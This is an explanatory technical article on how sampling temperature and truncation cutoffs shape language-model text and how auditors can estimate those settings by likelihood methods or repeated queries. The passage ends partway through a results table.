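# Inferring sampling temperature and decoding settings from a language model's own text

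## Decoding settings and the traces they leave in text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each by a random draw. The odds in that draw depend on the model and on a few decoding settings chosen by whoever runs it. These are mainly the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to appear, and cutoffs that exclude the least likely tokens. Because the settings affect which tokens appear, the text is evidence about them, and people have tried to infer them with statistics, with trained classifiers, and by asking the model that wrote the text. How well these methods can work depends on exactly what the settings do.

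### From scores to a token

Given the text so far, the model's neural network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1). The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give it in the form that includes temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

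Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "mat" with logit 2, "sofa" with logit 1 and "roof" with logit 0. The table shows the resulting probabilities at three temperatures and the effect of two cutoffs discussed below.

| Temperature | mat | sofa | roof | With top-k = 2 | Tokens that top-p = 0.85 keeps |
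|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, 0 | mat |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | mat, sofa |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | mat, sofa, roof |

Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not their ranking. At a given temperature, the ratio for two tokens depends only on the gap between their logits. The logit of "mat" is 1 higher than that of "sofa", so "mat" is $\exp(1/T)$ times as likely, which is 7.4 times at $T=0.5$, 2.7 times at $T=1$ and 1.6 times at $T=2$.

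The program then chooses a token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. At $T=1$, a number below 0.67 gives "mat", a number between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "sofa", and anything higher gives "roof". The program appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which computes new logits for the next position. A single early "roof" can therefore change all the text that follows.

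Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. It is the limit of the formula as $T$ approaches 0, where "mat" gets all the probability. It does not guarantee the most probable text overall, because it chooses the best token only one step at a time, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) points out. The formula divides by zero at exactly $T=0$, so programs treat that value as a special case. llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models locally, keeps only the highest logit when the temperature is zero or less, according to Mintlify's copy of the documentation. Output from a hosted service can still vary slightly at temperature 0, as Google's *Experiment with parameter values* warns, so two slightly different answers to the same prompt do not rule out greedy decoding.

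### Cutoffs, and the order in which programs apply them

Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest, then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they sum to 1. With k = 2 in the example, "roof" becomes impossible at every temperature, and its share is split between "mat" and "sofa" in proportion to their probabilities. Temperature changes the ratios between tokens' probabilities, while a cutoff sets the discarded tokens' probabilities to exactly zero and leaves the ratios among the rest unchanged.

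Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. That set may contain only one token when the model is nearly certain, and dozens when many words would fit. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. With that fraction set to 0.1, "roof" is excluded at $T=0.5$, where its probability is 0.016 and the threshold is 0.087, but kept at the two higher temperatures.

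The top-p column in the table assumes that the software applies temperature before top-p. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang all apply temperature before truncation, but that llama.cpp defaults to the opposite order. Under llama.cpp's order, top-p works on the $T=1$ probabilities, so it keeps only "mat" and "sofa" whatever the temperature. With the same settings of $T=2$ and top-p = 0.85, "roof" therefore has a 19% chance if temperature comes first and no chance under llama.cpp's default.

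The gap is much larger with a real vocabulary. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens each rule admitted as ten open models generated text. When temperature was applied first, the median top-p set at p = 0.9 grew from 2 tokens at $T=1$ to about 90,000 at $T=2$. The order matters much less near the usual defaults. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) reversed the order at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks changed by at most 4 points. The order does not affect top-k, because temperature does not change token ranks.

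Cutoffs also interact with each other. By default, llama.cpp applies top-k before top-p, and *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) notes that top-p then uses probabilities renormalized over the k remaining tokens. For example, at $T=1$, top-p = 0.7 alone keeps both "mat" and "sofa", because "mat" has a probability of only 0.67. After top-k = 2, "mat" has 0.73, which exceeds the threshold, so top-p removes "sofa" too. In *Sampling args in llama-server*, Ewerlof lists nine stages in the server's default chain, including several repetition penalties, with temperature last, so a report of "temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9" leaves out much of the chain.

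### The sampler lies outside the network

Decoding settings take effect after the network has finished its computation for the step. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, covers 29 decoding configurations: seven temperatures crossed with four truncation settings, plus greedy decoding. The researchers ran the network once, stored the logits, and used them to compute the probabilities for all 29.

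For a given text, the logits are the same whether the temperature is 0.1 or 2. The setting affects the network only through the tokens the sampler picks, once they are fed back as input. Before the first token of a first reply, there are no such tokens, so the network has no information about the settings unless the prompt includes them. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) makes the same point about self-reports, arguing that the model has no direct access to its temperature and that the causal link between the setting and an accurate report of it runs through the text of the conversation, most of which the model produced. Anyone else can read that text too, so it is not obvious that the model has any advantage in judging it.

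### What the settings leave behind

The best-known trace of a low temperature is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continue 5,000 passages for up to 200 tokens under various settings. They counted an output as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also computed each output's perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens are under the model, on average. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

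| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k = 40, T = 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k = 40, T = 1 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| T = 0.9, no cutoff | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-p = 0.95, T = 1 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| T = 1, no cutoff | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. Truncation can then force the loop to continue at a given position. With top-p = 0.9 and no change of temperature, this happens when the token that continues the loop holds 90% of the probability, because no other token is left after the cutoff. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* shows that 82.3% is enough when a temperature of 0.7 is applied first, because the lower temperature raises 82.3% to 90% before the top-p cutoff.

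GPT-2 is a very old model, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to current ones, but newer models can still loop at low temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or degraded performance. At low temperature a model also gives much the same answer each time, which is easy to miss when looking at a single text.

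Sampling at high temperature leaves improbable tokens in the text. In Holtzman and colleagues' samples, GPT-2 produced a bird called the "umidauda" at $T=1$ with no cutoff, so even the neutral setting was high enough to cause problems for that model. Current models differ widely in how much high temperature affects them. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 in thirteen open models, without truncation, six lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, mostly because their output ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer. The other seven lost at most 10. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which has the same base model and differs only in later training, lost 19. Garbled text can therefore be a sign of a temperature of 1.3 in some models, but in others the lack of it is only weak evidence that the temperature was lower.

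Truncation prevents rare tokens from being sampled, but this is hard to detect from one text because most rare tokens would not have appeared anyway. The presence of a rare token is much stronger evidence that a particular truncation setting was not used. For example, if a text contains a token that the model ranked 60th at that position, the token was not sampled with top-k = 50.

Truncation can also hide the temperature. Roush and colleagues tested top-nσ, which keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature shrinks the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens survive at any temperature. They had ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction and another model grade each stretch of the text from 1 to 10. Under top-nσ, the opening stretch scored 5.1 at $T=2$ and 5.2 at $T=1$. Under top-p, top-k or no cutoff,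 the texts at $T=2$ were incoherent from the first paragraph. Incoherence therefore suggests a high temperature and a loose cutoff, but coherence alone does not suggest a low temperature.

The strength of the trace also depends on the task. Wiher and colleagues found that the effects of a decoding method vary a good deal between tasks such as translation and story writing. One reason to expect this is that temperature has little effect on the choice when one token is far ahead. If the top token leads the next by 10 logits, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1 at $T=1$ and still 148 to 1 at $T=2$, so the model will almost certainly pick it at either temperature. Only positions where several tokens are plausible carry much information about the temperature. A story has many of these, while a correct sum or a line of boilerplate code may have almost none.

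(Temperature and cutoffs are not the only things that act on the draw. Some providers add a watermark by letting a secret key and the preceding tokens bias the choice, as Raschka explains. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* cautions that outputs of some older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark when the sampling settings are not the defaults.)

### Who wants to know, and what they have to work with

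An auditor checking a published benchmark result has good reason to ask about the sampler settings. In Roush and colleagues' tests of coding agents at $T=2$, changing only the truncation rule took the same model from resolving 62% of software issues to resolving none. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run the text through the model to get the probability of every token. A single text is then enough to start estimating the temperature. In the three-token example, "roof" is about twelve times as likely at $T=2$ as at $T=0.5$, and the auditor can add up such evidence over a few hundred positions.

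Users of hosted models rarely have those probabilities, and they are losing control of the settings too. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) states that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5 may return the same error. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference states that support for parameters differs by model. Schmalbach, citing Google's developer guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the three parameters but ignores them, so a user who sets temperature to 0.2 may never learn that the setting had no effect. Such a user can send the same prompt many times and count how often each word appears. In the example, a thousand draws would give "roof" about 90 times at $T=1$ and about 186 times at $T=2$. Under top-k = 2 it would never appear.

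Readers who have no access to the model, and perhaps don't know which model it was, have to judge the settings from the loops, odd words and blandness described above. Their estimates need to be compared with a guess made without reading the text. La Rosa notes that typical default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0 (0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp, 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces), though Mistral suggests 0.15 for some of its models. A guess of "around 0.8" will therefore often be roughly right for text found outside experiments, so an estimate near that value doesn't demonstrate any skill at inferring temperature from text.

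Finally, one can ask the model that wrote the text about its settings. Temperature is unusually well suited to research on whether language models have any knowledge of themselves. The experimenter sets it and so knows the right answer. It can change between conversations, so a model cannot simply have memorised it in training. And, as Comșa and Shanahan observe, it has no direct analogue in humans, so a model cannot produce a convincing report by imitating what people write about their own minds.

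## Estimating temperature from one text with a model's probabilities

With an open model's weights, an auditor can estimate the temperature behind a single text by maximum likelihood, choosing the temperature that gives the text's tokens the highest probability. The auditor runs the prompt and text through the network together to get the logits at every position in one pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to check what a hosting company ran, reports that such a pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. One pass is enough for every candidate temperature, because temperature acts only after the network has finished.

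### Deriving the estimate

Let $u_{t,i}$ be the logit of token $i$ at position $t$, and let $x_t$ be the token that appears there. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula and adding up over the text gives the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(T)=\sum_t\left[\frac{u_{t,x_t}}{T}-\log\sum_i \exp\left(\frac{u_{t,i}}{T}\right)\right]$$

To find the peak, it is easier to differentiate with respect to $\beta = 1/T$. The first term then contributes the observed logit. The second contributes the expected logit, which is the average of all the logits at that position, weighted by their probabilities $p_{t,i}(T)$ at temperature $T$:

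$$\frac{d\ell}{d\beta}=\sum_t\left[u_{t,x_t}-\sum_i p_{t,i}(T)\,u_{t,i}\right]$$

At the peak this is zero, so the best temperature is the one at which the summed observed logits equal the summed expected logits:

$$\sum_t u_{t,x_t}=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_T[u_t]$$

The right-hand side falls steadily as $T$ rises, because a higher temperature shifts probability towards tokens with low logits. The equation therefore has at most one solution, which a program can find by repeatedly halving an interval. Adding a constant to every logit at a position changes both sides equally, so log-probabilities work as well as raw logits.

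In the earlier example, "mat" has a logit of 2, "sofa" 1 and "roof" 0. Suppose that 100 draws give 80 "mat", 16 "sofa" and 4 "roof". The observed logits add up to 176, a mean of 1.76. The expected logit is 1.58 at $T=1$ and 1.85 at $T=0.5$, so the answer lies between those temperatures. Writing $x$ for $\exp(1/T)$, the odds of the three words are $x^2 : x : 1$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{2x^2+x}{x^2+x+1}=1.76$$

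The positive solution is $x = 4.72$, which gives $T = 1/\ln 4.72 = 0.64$. At that temperature the expected counts are 79.6, 16.9 and 3.6, close to the observed ones.

A real text has one draw at each of many positions instead of many draws at a single position, but the sums work the same way. The positions don't have to be independent, because each probability is already conditioned on the preceding tokens.

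At the maximum-likelihood temperature, the total surprisal of a text equals its total entropy. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the entropy of a position is the average surprisal of the tokens the sampler could draw there. A predictable text therefore wasn't necessarily sampled at a low temperature. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of sequential numbers has a lower average surprisal than a list of random numbers, even when the sampler worked correctly for both. Judging by perplexity alone, one would wrongly conclude that the sequential list was sampled at a lower temperature. The likelihood method avoids this mistake because it compares each list's surprisal with its own entropy, which is also lower for the sequential list.

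### How precise the estimate is

The precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood peaks. Its second derivative with respect to $1/T$ is minus the sum of the logit variances, where $\mathrm{Var}_T(u_t)$ measures how widely the logits at position $t$ vary under the probabilities at temperature $T$. Converting the error in $1/T$ into an error in $T$ multiplies it by $T^2$, so the standard error is approximately

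$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat T)\approx\frac{\hat T^2}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}_{\hat T}(u_t)}}$$

In the example, the variance at the estimated temperature is 0.254 per draw, or 25.4 in total. The standard error is $0.415/5.04$, or about 0.08. Inverting a 95% interval for $1/T$ gives an interval for $T$ of 0.52 to 0.86. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

The next table applies the formula to 100 draws from the same three words at other temperatures.

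| True temperature | Logit variance per draw | Standard error | Error relative to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 3.1 | 62% |

Near zero temperature, almost every draw is the top token, so the variance collapses. The 24% at $T=0.2$ is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that some other tokens turn up. At that temperature there is a 51% chance that all 100 draws are "mat", in which case the estimate is exactly 0. Temperatures of 0.05 and 0.1 would almost certainly produce the same text. From such a text, the auditor can give only an upper limit, which here would be about 0.28, since any higher temperature would produce 100 "mat" in a row less than 5% of the time.

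At high temperatures, by contrast, the draw approaches a uniform choice and the variance levels off, while $T^2$ keeps growing. Raising the temperature from 5 to 6 hardly changes the odds, so the difference is hard to detect from the text. The logits of a full vocabulary vary much more than these three, so this only matters at higher temperatures.

Physicists meet the same limits when they measure real temperatures. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains that the softmax formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. The negative logit corresponds to the energy. In *Quantum dial* (2026), the information that one energy measurement carries about temperature is the energy variance divided by $T^4$ (apart from a constant factor), which leads to the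 standard error above. *From spectral structure to sensing limits in quantum thermometry* (2026) links that variance to heat capacity, so a system whose energy responds strongly to temperature makes a better thermometer. Heat capacity approaches zero as temperature approaches absolute zero, and *Tight bound on finite-resolution quantum thermometry at low temperatures* (2020) concludes that the relative error must then grow without limit, whatever the measurement. The analogy is incomplete because a language model applies the formula to one token at a time, given the tokens before it, and not to the text as a whole.

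*Quantum dial* also gives the relative error for a system with two energy levels, which corresponds to a position where only two tokens are plausible. By that formula, a position is most informative when the gap between the two logits is about 2.4 times the temperature. At $T=1$, one such position carries about 97 times as much information as one where the top token leads by 10 logits. An auditor can therefore learn as much from thirty open choices in a story as from nearly 3,000 tokens of boilerplate.

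Karvonen and colleagues took measurements that give a rough idea of the precision for real text. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 2,000 chat prompts at $T=1$, with top-k = 50 and top-p = 0.95, and then again at $T=1.1$. They scored both sets of answers as if the temperature had been 1. The mean surprisal was about 0.51 per token for the first set and 0.62 for the second, and individual tokens varied with a standard deviation of about 0.93. Over 200 tokens, the mean is uncertain by about 0.07, which corresponds to about 0.06 in temperature. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same rise in temperature moved the mean only from 0.27 to 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.59, so 200 tokens leave the temperature uncertain by about 0.2. The maximum-likelihood estimate should be somewhat more precise for both models, because it accounts for the entropy at each position.

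### Tests on generated and human text

Nikolay Mikhaylovskiy tested the likelihood method in *Estimating Text Temperature* (2026) with a wide selection of small and medium-sized language models. The test set had ten 200-token texts for each temperature in a series from 0.001 to 2.401. When a model scored its own text, the estimates were distorted at both ends of this range. Some distortion is unavoidable at the low end, because 200 tokens rarely contain enough departures from the model's top choice to distinguish one very low temperature from another.

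Mikhaylovskiy then used the best estimator, Qwen3 14B, on collections of mostly human writing. Most of the estimated temperatures were close to 1.0. The estimate was lower for Python code, at about 0.92, and higher for jokes, at about 1.10. It was also about 1.1 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and AG News, a collection of news articles.

People don't write by sampling from Qwen's probabilities, so these numbers measure how much one would have to flatten or sharpen those probabilities to fit the text best, not a setting used to generate it. One should expect values near 1 because pretraining adjusts the network to make its training text as probable as possible at $T=1$. If some other temperature fitted that text better, training could improve the fit just by rescaling the logits. The results mean that Qwen's probabilities were slightly too spread out for the Python code and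 slightly too concentrated for the jokes.

An estimate of 1.0 is no evidence that a machine wrote the text, because we would expect the same estimate from a model sampling at $T=1$ and from a person writing the kind of text the model was trained on.

### Why the estimate depends on the reference model

Doubling both the logits and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged, so no amount of text can distinguish the two cases. If a second reference model (the model whose probabilities the auditor uses) gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" logits of 4, 2 and 0, the same counts of 80, 16 and 4 give an estimated temperature of 1.29 instead of 0.64, and the standard error also doubles. This ambiguity is well known in statistical physics, where researchers infer the strength of interactions from observed states. *Learning and Testing Inverse Statistical Problems For Interacting Systems Undergoing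 Phase Transition* (2025) notes that the unknown strengths always appear multiplied by the inverse temperature, so the data determine only the product.

When the reference model is the one that wrote the text, its weights fix the scale for temperature, so the method estimates the value the operator set. A model might in principle benefit from having its own weights for this reason. With any other reference model, the estimate also reflects differences in how strongly the two models concentrate probability on their top tokens.

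Tuning a model to follow instructions seems to change how sharp its probabilities are. In *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (2025), Mikhaylovskiy looked for the temperatures at which generated text follows two regularities of human writing: how word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest, and how vocabulary grows with the length of a text. The best temperature was close to 1 for base models other than the large Llama models, and higher for instruction-tuned models. This would happen if tuning sharpened the probabilities, so that a model needed a higher temperature to produce the same variety. A tuned reference model would then tend to overestimate the temperature of a base model's text.

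The choice of reference model also affects estimates from other methods. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, repeatedly queried GPT-4.1 nano at a nominal temperature of 0 and found that its answers still varied. With SmolLM3-3B as the reference model, the temperature that best matched this variation was 0.05, while with Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.10.

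In Mikhaylovskiy's cross-model tests, models from the same family as the one that wrote the text estimated its temperature best. Distilled reasoning models, which learn from the output of a larger reasoning model, often overestimated the temperature, which would happen if their probabilities were sharper than the writing model's. For some pairs of models, the estimates did not correlate with the true temperature.

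A difference in sharpness can't explain that last result, because on its own it would multiply every estimate by the same factor, which an auditor could correct for by scoring a few texts of known temperature. Disagreement about which tokens are likely causes worse errors. Suppose the reference model reverses the top two words, with a logit of 2 for "sofa" and 1 for "mat". The counts of 80, 16 and 4 now have a mean logit of 1.12, and the estimate rises to 5.5. If the writer used greedy decoding and produced "mat" every time, the mean would be exactly 1, the same as for a uniform choice among the three words, so the estimate would be infinite. A colder text can therefore give a higher estimate at such positions, and if there are enough of them, the correlation can disappear.

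Even a compressed copy of a model has slightly different probabilities from the original. Karvonen and colleagues generated text with a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose weights they had reduced to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, and scored the text with the original model. The mean surprisal was 0.56, about halfway between the original's values at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.1. An auditor who didn't know about the compression could easily mistake this for a temperature of 1.05.

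### Missing context and altered text

Even with the right model, an auditor will compute the wrong logits without everything that preceded the text. For example, if a user asks for a story about a lighthouse, the word "lighthouse" becomes likely in the reply. Without the prompt, the same word seems improbable, which pushes the temperature estimate up.

Even a rough substitute for the prompt can improve detection of machine-written text. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) puts a generic prompt in front of a passage before scoring it. Compared with scoring without a prompt, this raised AUROC by about 13% and 15% in two tests with Qwen2.5-3B, and by about 5% and 6% with Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the probability that a random machine text gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. A clause presenting the passage as a response to a user's request made the largest individual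 contribution. These tests measured detection, not temperature, but both calculations rely on the same token probabilities.

Chat software also adds text that the user never sees. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the answers with those from their own copy of the model. Cerebras and DeepInfra, two of the three companies that diverged most, used an older chat template (the standard text that software wraps around each message) with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues thought this probably explained much of the difference. An auditor using the wrong template would find tokens in these temperature-0 answers that did not seem to be the top choice, and would wrongly conclude that the temperature was above 0.

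Just a few such tokens can distort a low estimate. Suppose a text has 200 positions where only two tokens are plausible and the top one leads by 2 logits. The estimate is 0 if the top token appears every time, but 0.38 if the other token appears once. Numerical differences can also cause such exceptions, because two programs running the same model can give the same tokens different probabilities, as *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) notes.

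Hidden reasoning raises the same problem as a missing prompt. A reasoning model may write pages of reasoning before its visible answer, and many providers don't show all of it. If the model has already calculated a number there, that number is almost certain to appear in the answer, but an auditor who sees only the answer would give it a low probability. With the full reasoning, the auditor could correct the probabilities, but they might show that the answer had little freedom to vary, in which case most of the evidence about temperature would be in the reasoning.

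Another complication is that the auditor usually has the text but not the tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that many token sequences spell the same text, while a standard tokenizer always returns the same one. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) discusses how the model can generate the others. If the sampler picked "so" and then "fa", the tokenizer may return the single token "sofa", and the auditor would score one choice instead of the two the sampler made.

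The effect is probably small for ordinary text. Chirkova and colleagues, cited in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found that allowing for alternative tokenizations changed the log-likelihood by less than half a percent in most cases. High temperatures produce more odd fragments, so alternative tokenizations could partly explain the distortion at the top of Mikhaylovskiy's range. A reference model with a different tokenizer has a more basic problem, because its token positions don't line up with the points where the writing model sampled.

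Later editing can move the estimate in either direction. Removing the least likely words from a text sampled at a high temperature lowers the estimate, while inserting even one word that the model would hardly ever choose can raise it. Suppose 200 draws from the example give an estimate of 1.00, with a standard error of 0.11. Replacing one typical word with a word whose logit is −10 raises the estimate to about 1.15.

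Detecting machine text is less sensitive to edits than estimating its temperature, because a detector only has to classify the text as human or machine. Edits can change the estimated temperature a lot without changing that classification. *DetectGPT* (2023), a likelihood-based detection method, kept its AUROC above 0.8 even when nearly a quarter of the text had been replaced.

### Ignoring a cutoff makes text look colder

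The derivation above assumes that the sampler could have picked any token. If a cutoff removed the unlikely ones, the observed logits are higher than temperature alone would make them, and the estimate is too low. With top-k = 2 in the three-word example, long runs of draws at $T=1$ and $T=2$ give estimates of 0.69 and 0.90. Even a uniform choice between "mat" and "sofa" would give only 1.20. More text reduces the standard error but doesn't correct this bias.

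The effect is large in real text as well. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered top-p from 0.95 to 0.85 for Llama 3.1 8B and kept the temperature at 1, the mean surprisal fell from about 0.51 to 0.37. This drop is larger than the rise from increasing the temperature by 0.1.

If the auditor knows the cutoff, they can correct for it by calculating the expected logit only over the tokens that the cutoff allows. In the top-k = 2 example, this gives the correct temperatures of 1 and 2. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the likelihood can jump as tokens enter or leave the allowed set, so calculating it over a fine grid of temperatures is safer than relying on the derivative.

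Assuming a cutoff that the sampler didn't use is also risky, because a single token outside the allowed set gives the whole text a probability of zero. This can happen even with the right settings. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 2,500 had zero probability when scored under the settings that produced it, so a practical calculation should allow for a small rate of such errors.

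The auditor has to leave out the cutoff when scoring human writing. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) found that typical cutoffs would exclude 8% to 18% of the tokens that people chose. As a result, machine text generated with a cutoff will tend to seem lower in temperature than human text when the auditor scores both without one, even if the machine's temperature was 1.

Sometimes the text suggests a cutoff. Counts of 76 "mat", 24 "sofa" and no "roof" have a mean logit of 1.76, so the basic formula gives a temperature of 0.64, the same as for counts of 80, 16 and 4. But without a cutoff, 100 draws at that temperature would have only a 2.6% chance of containing no "roof". If the sampler used top-k = 2, the estimate becomes 0.87. One text is often too short to decide between these explanations, and establishing the cutoff usually takes repeated queries.

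## Finding cutoffs and combined settings by querying a system

An auditor who has the model's probabilities can find a lower limit on a top-k or top-p cutoff from a single text. For top-k, the limit is the largest rank number among the sampled tokens. Top-p allows a token only if the tokens ranked above it have a total probability below p, so that total is a lower limit on p for any sampled token. In the three-word example at $T=1$, "mat" has a probability of 0.67, and "mat" and "sofa" together have 0.91. If "sofa" appears even once, p must be above 0.67, and if "roof" appears, p must be above 0.91.

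These limits are also the maximum-likelihood estimates. Suppose the temperature is 1, and let $S_t(k)$ be the total probability of the k most likely tokens at position $t$. Top-k divides the probability of each surviving token by this total, so the likelihood of the text is

$$L(k)=\prod_t \frac{p_t(x_t)}{S_t(k)}$$

provided that every token ranks within the top k. If any token doesn't, the likelihood is zero. Raising k increases every denominator, which makes the text less probable. The likelihood is therefore highest at the smallest k that allows the whole text, which is the highest rank observed. By the same argument, the best value of p lies just above the largest probability mass ranked above any sampled token.

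Both estimates tend to be too low, because the last allowed token may never have been sampled. The top-k estimate can be far too low. If the 50th-ranked token typically has a probability of 0.001, a text with 200 positions has only an 18% chance of containing a token of that rank. The estimate of p is usually closer. When many tokens each have a small probability, the total probability of the tokens ranked above the sampled one is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and p. The largest of n such totals falls short of p by about $p/(n+1)$ on average, or about 0.02 for p = 0.9 and 50 positions.

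A low temperature can be mistaken for truncation, because it makes the tokens that a cutoff would remove rare. At $T=0.3$, "roof" has a probability of only 0.0012, so there is an 88% chance that it never appears in 100 draws. If it doesn't appear, an auditor who assumed $T=1$ would estimate that k is 2. The ratio of the other two words' counts would reveal the mistake, because "mat" is 28 times as likely as "sofa" at $T=0.3$ but only 2.7 times as likely under top-k = 2 at $T=1$. The auditor therefore has to estimate the temperature and the cutoff together. If the software applies temperature before top-p, the lower bound on p also depends on the temperature. If "sofa" appears in the output, p must be above 0.67 at $T=1$, but above 0.87 at $T=0.5$.

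Each limit also depends on the single most extreme token in the text. If the auditor scores that token wrongly, perhaps because the prompt is missing, the estimate of k could jump from 40 to 4,000.

### Sending the same prompt many times

Someone who can query the system can send the same prompt thousands of times and record only the first token of each response. Unlike the tokens of a single text, these tokens all come from the same distribution, so their frequencies approximate its probabilities. If the system uses a cutoff, the list of tokens, ordered by frequency, ends abruptly instead of trailing off into rare ones.

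In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built a complete procedure on this idea. They presented it as an attack on companies that sold writing tools based on models such as GPT-3 and had paid to tune the settings. They estimated that paying people to compare nine configurations would cost $63,000. They tested the procedure on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, using settings they had chosen themselves. All three models are now obsolete, but the logic still applies to any system that draws tokens the same way.

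The procedure begins by checking whether the output varies. If it never does, the system probably isn't sampling. Even if every token in a 50-token reply had a probability of 99%, the chance of a sampling system returning that reply 20 times in a row would be about 1 in 23,000. A short factual question is a poor choice for this check, since a sampler could easily give the same one-word answer 20 times.

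A system whose output never varies may be using greedy decoding or beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. To tell them apart, Naseh and colleagues request one token, then two, then three, and so on. Beam search can change earlier tokens as the text grows, because a candidate that was behind may overtake the leader, while greedy decoding never changes them. In their example, "Students opened their doors to the public" became "Students opened their doors for the first time" when the system was allowed one more token. The highest rank among the tokens that appear at any one position gives an estimate of the number of candidates. In a simulation of 1,000 systems, the check always identified the right method.

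### Temperature from two counts

If the output does vary, the next step is to estimate the temperature. The investigator needs the model's own probabilities for two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the observed shares of queries that returned them, $q_1$ and $q_2$. By the softmax formula, the two ratios depend only on the gap between the logits:

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\exp(u_1-u_2),\qquad \frac{q_1}{q_2}=\exp\left(\frac{u_1-u_2}{T}\right)$$

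Taking logarithms and dividing the first by the second gives

$$T=\frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(q_1/q_2)}$$

A cutoff doesn't change the ratio of two tokens' probabilities as long as both tokens survive it, because top-k and top-p divide the probabilities of all surviving tokens by the same total. Naseh and colleagues prove this for software that applies temperature first, but it also holds for the opposite order, since temperature then acts on the same two logits. This is an advantage over the likelihood estimate from a single text, which is too low if the auditor ignores a cutoff.

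For example, suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, and they appear 6,000 and 2,000 times in 10,000 queries. The temperature is then $\ln 2/\ln 3$, or about 0.63. With counts $n_1$ and $n_2$, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat T)\approx\frac{\hat T}{\ln(q_1/q_2)}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

which is 0.015 here. With 1,000 queries it would be 0.047, which fits the finding of Naseh and colleagues that 1,000 queries were too few and 10,000 were enough.

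As with a single text, a prompt where one token is much more likely than the others provides little information about the temperature. Comparing two equally likely tokens doesn't help either, because they appear equally often at any temperature. A third token allows a check, because every pair should give the same temperature.

The table shows some of the estimates Naseh and colleagues obtained, with the variation between repeated attempts.

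| Model | Cutoff | True temperature | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
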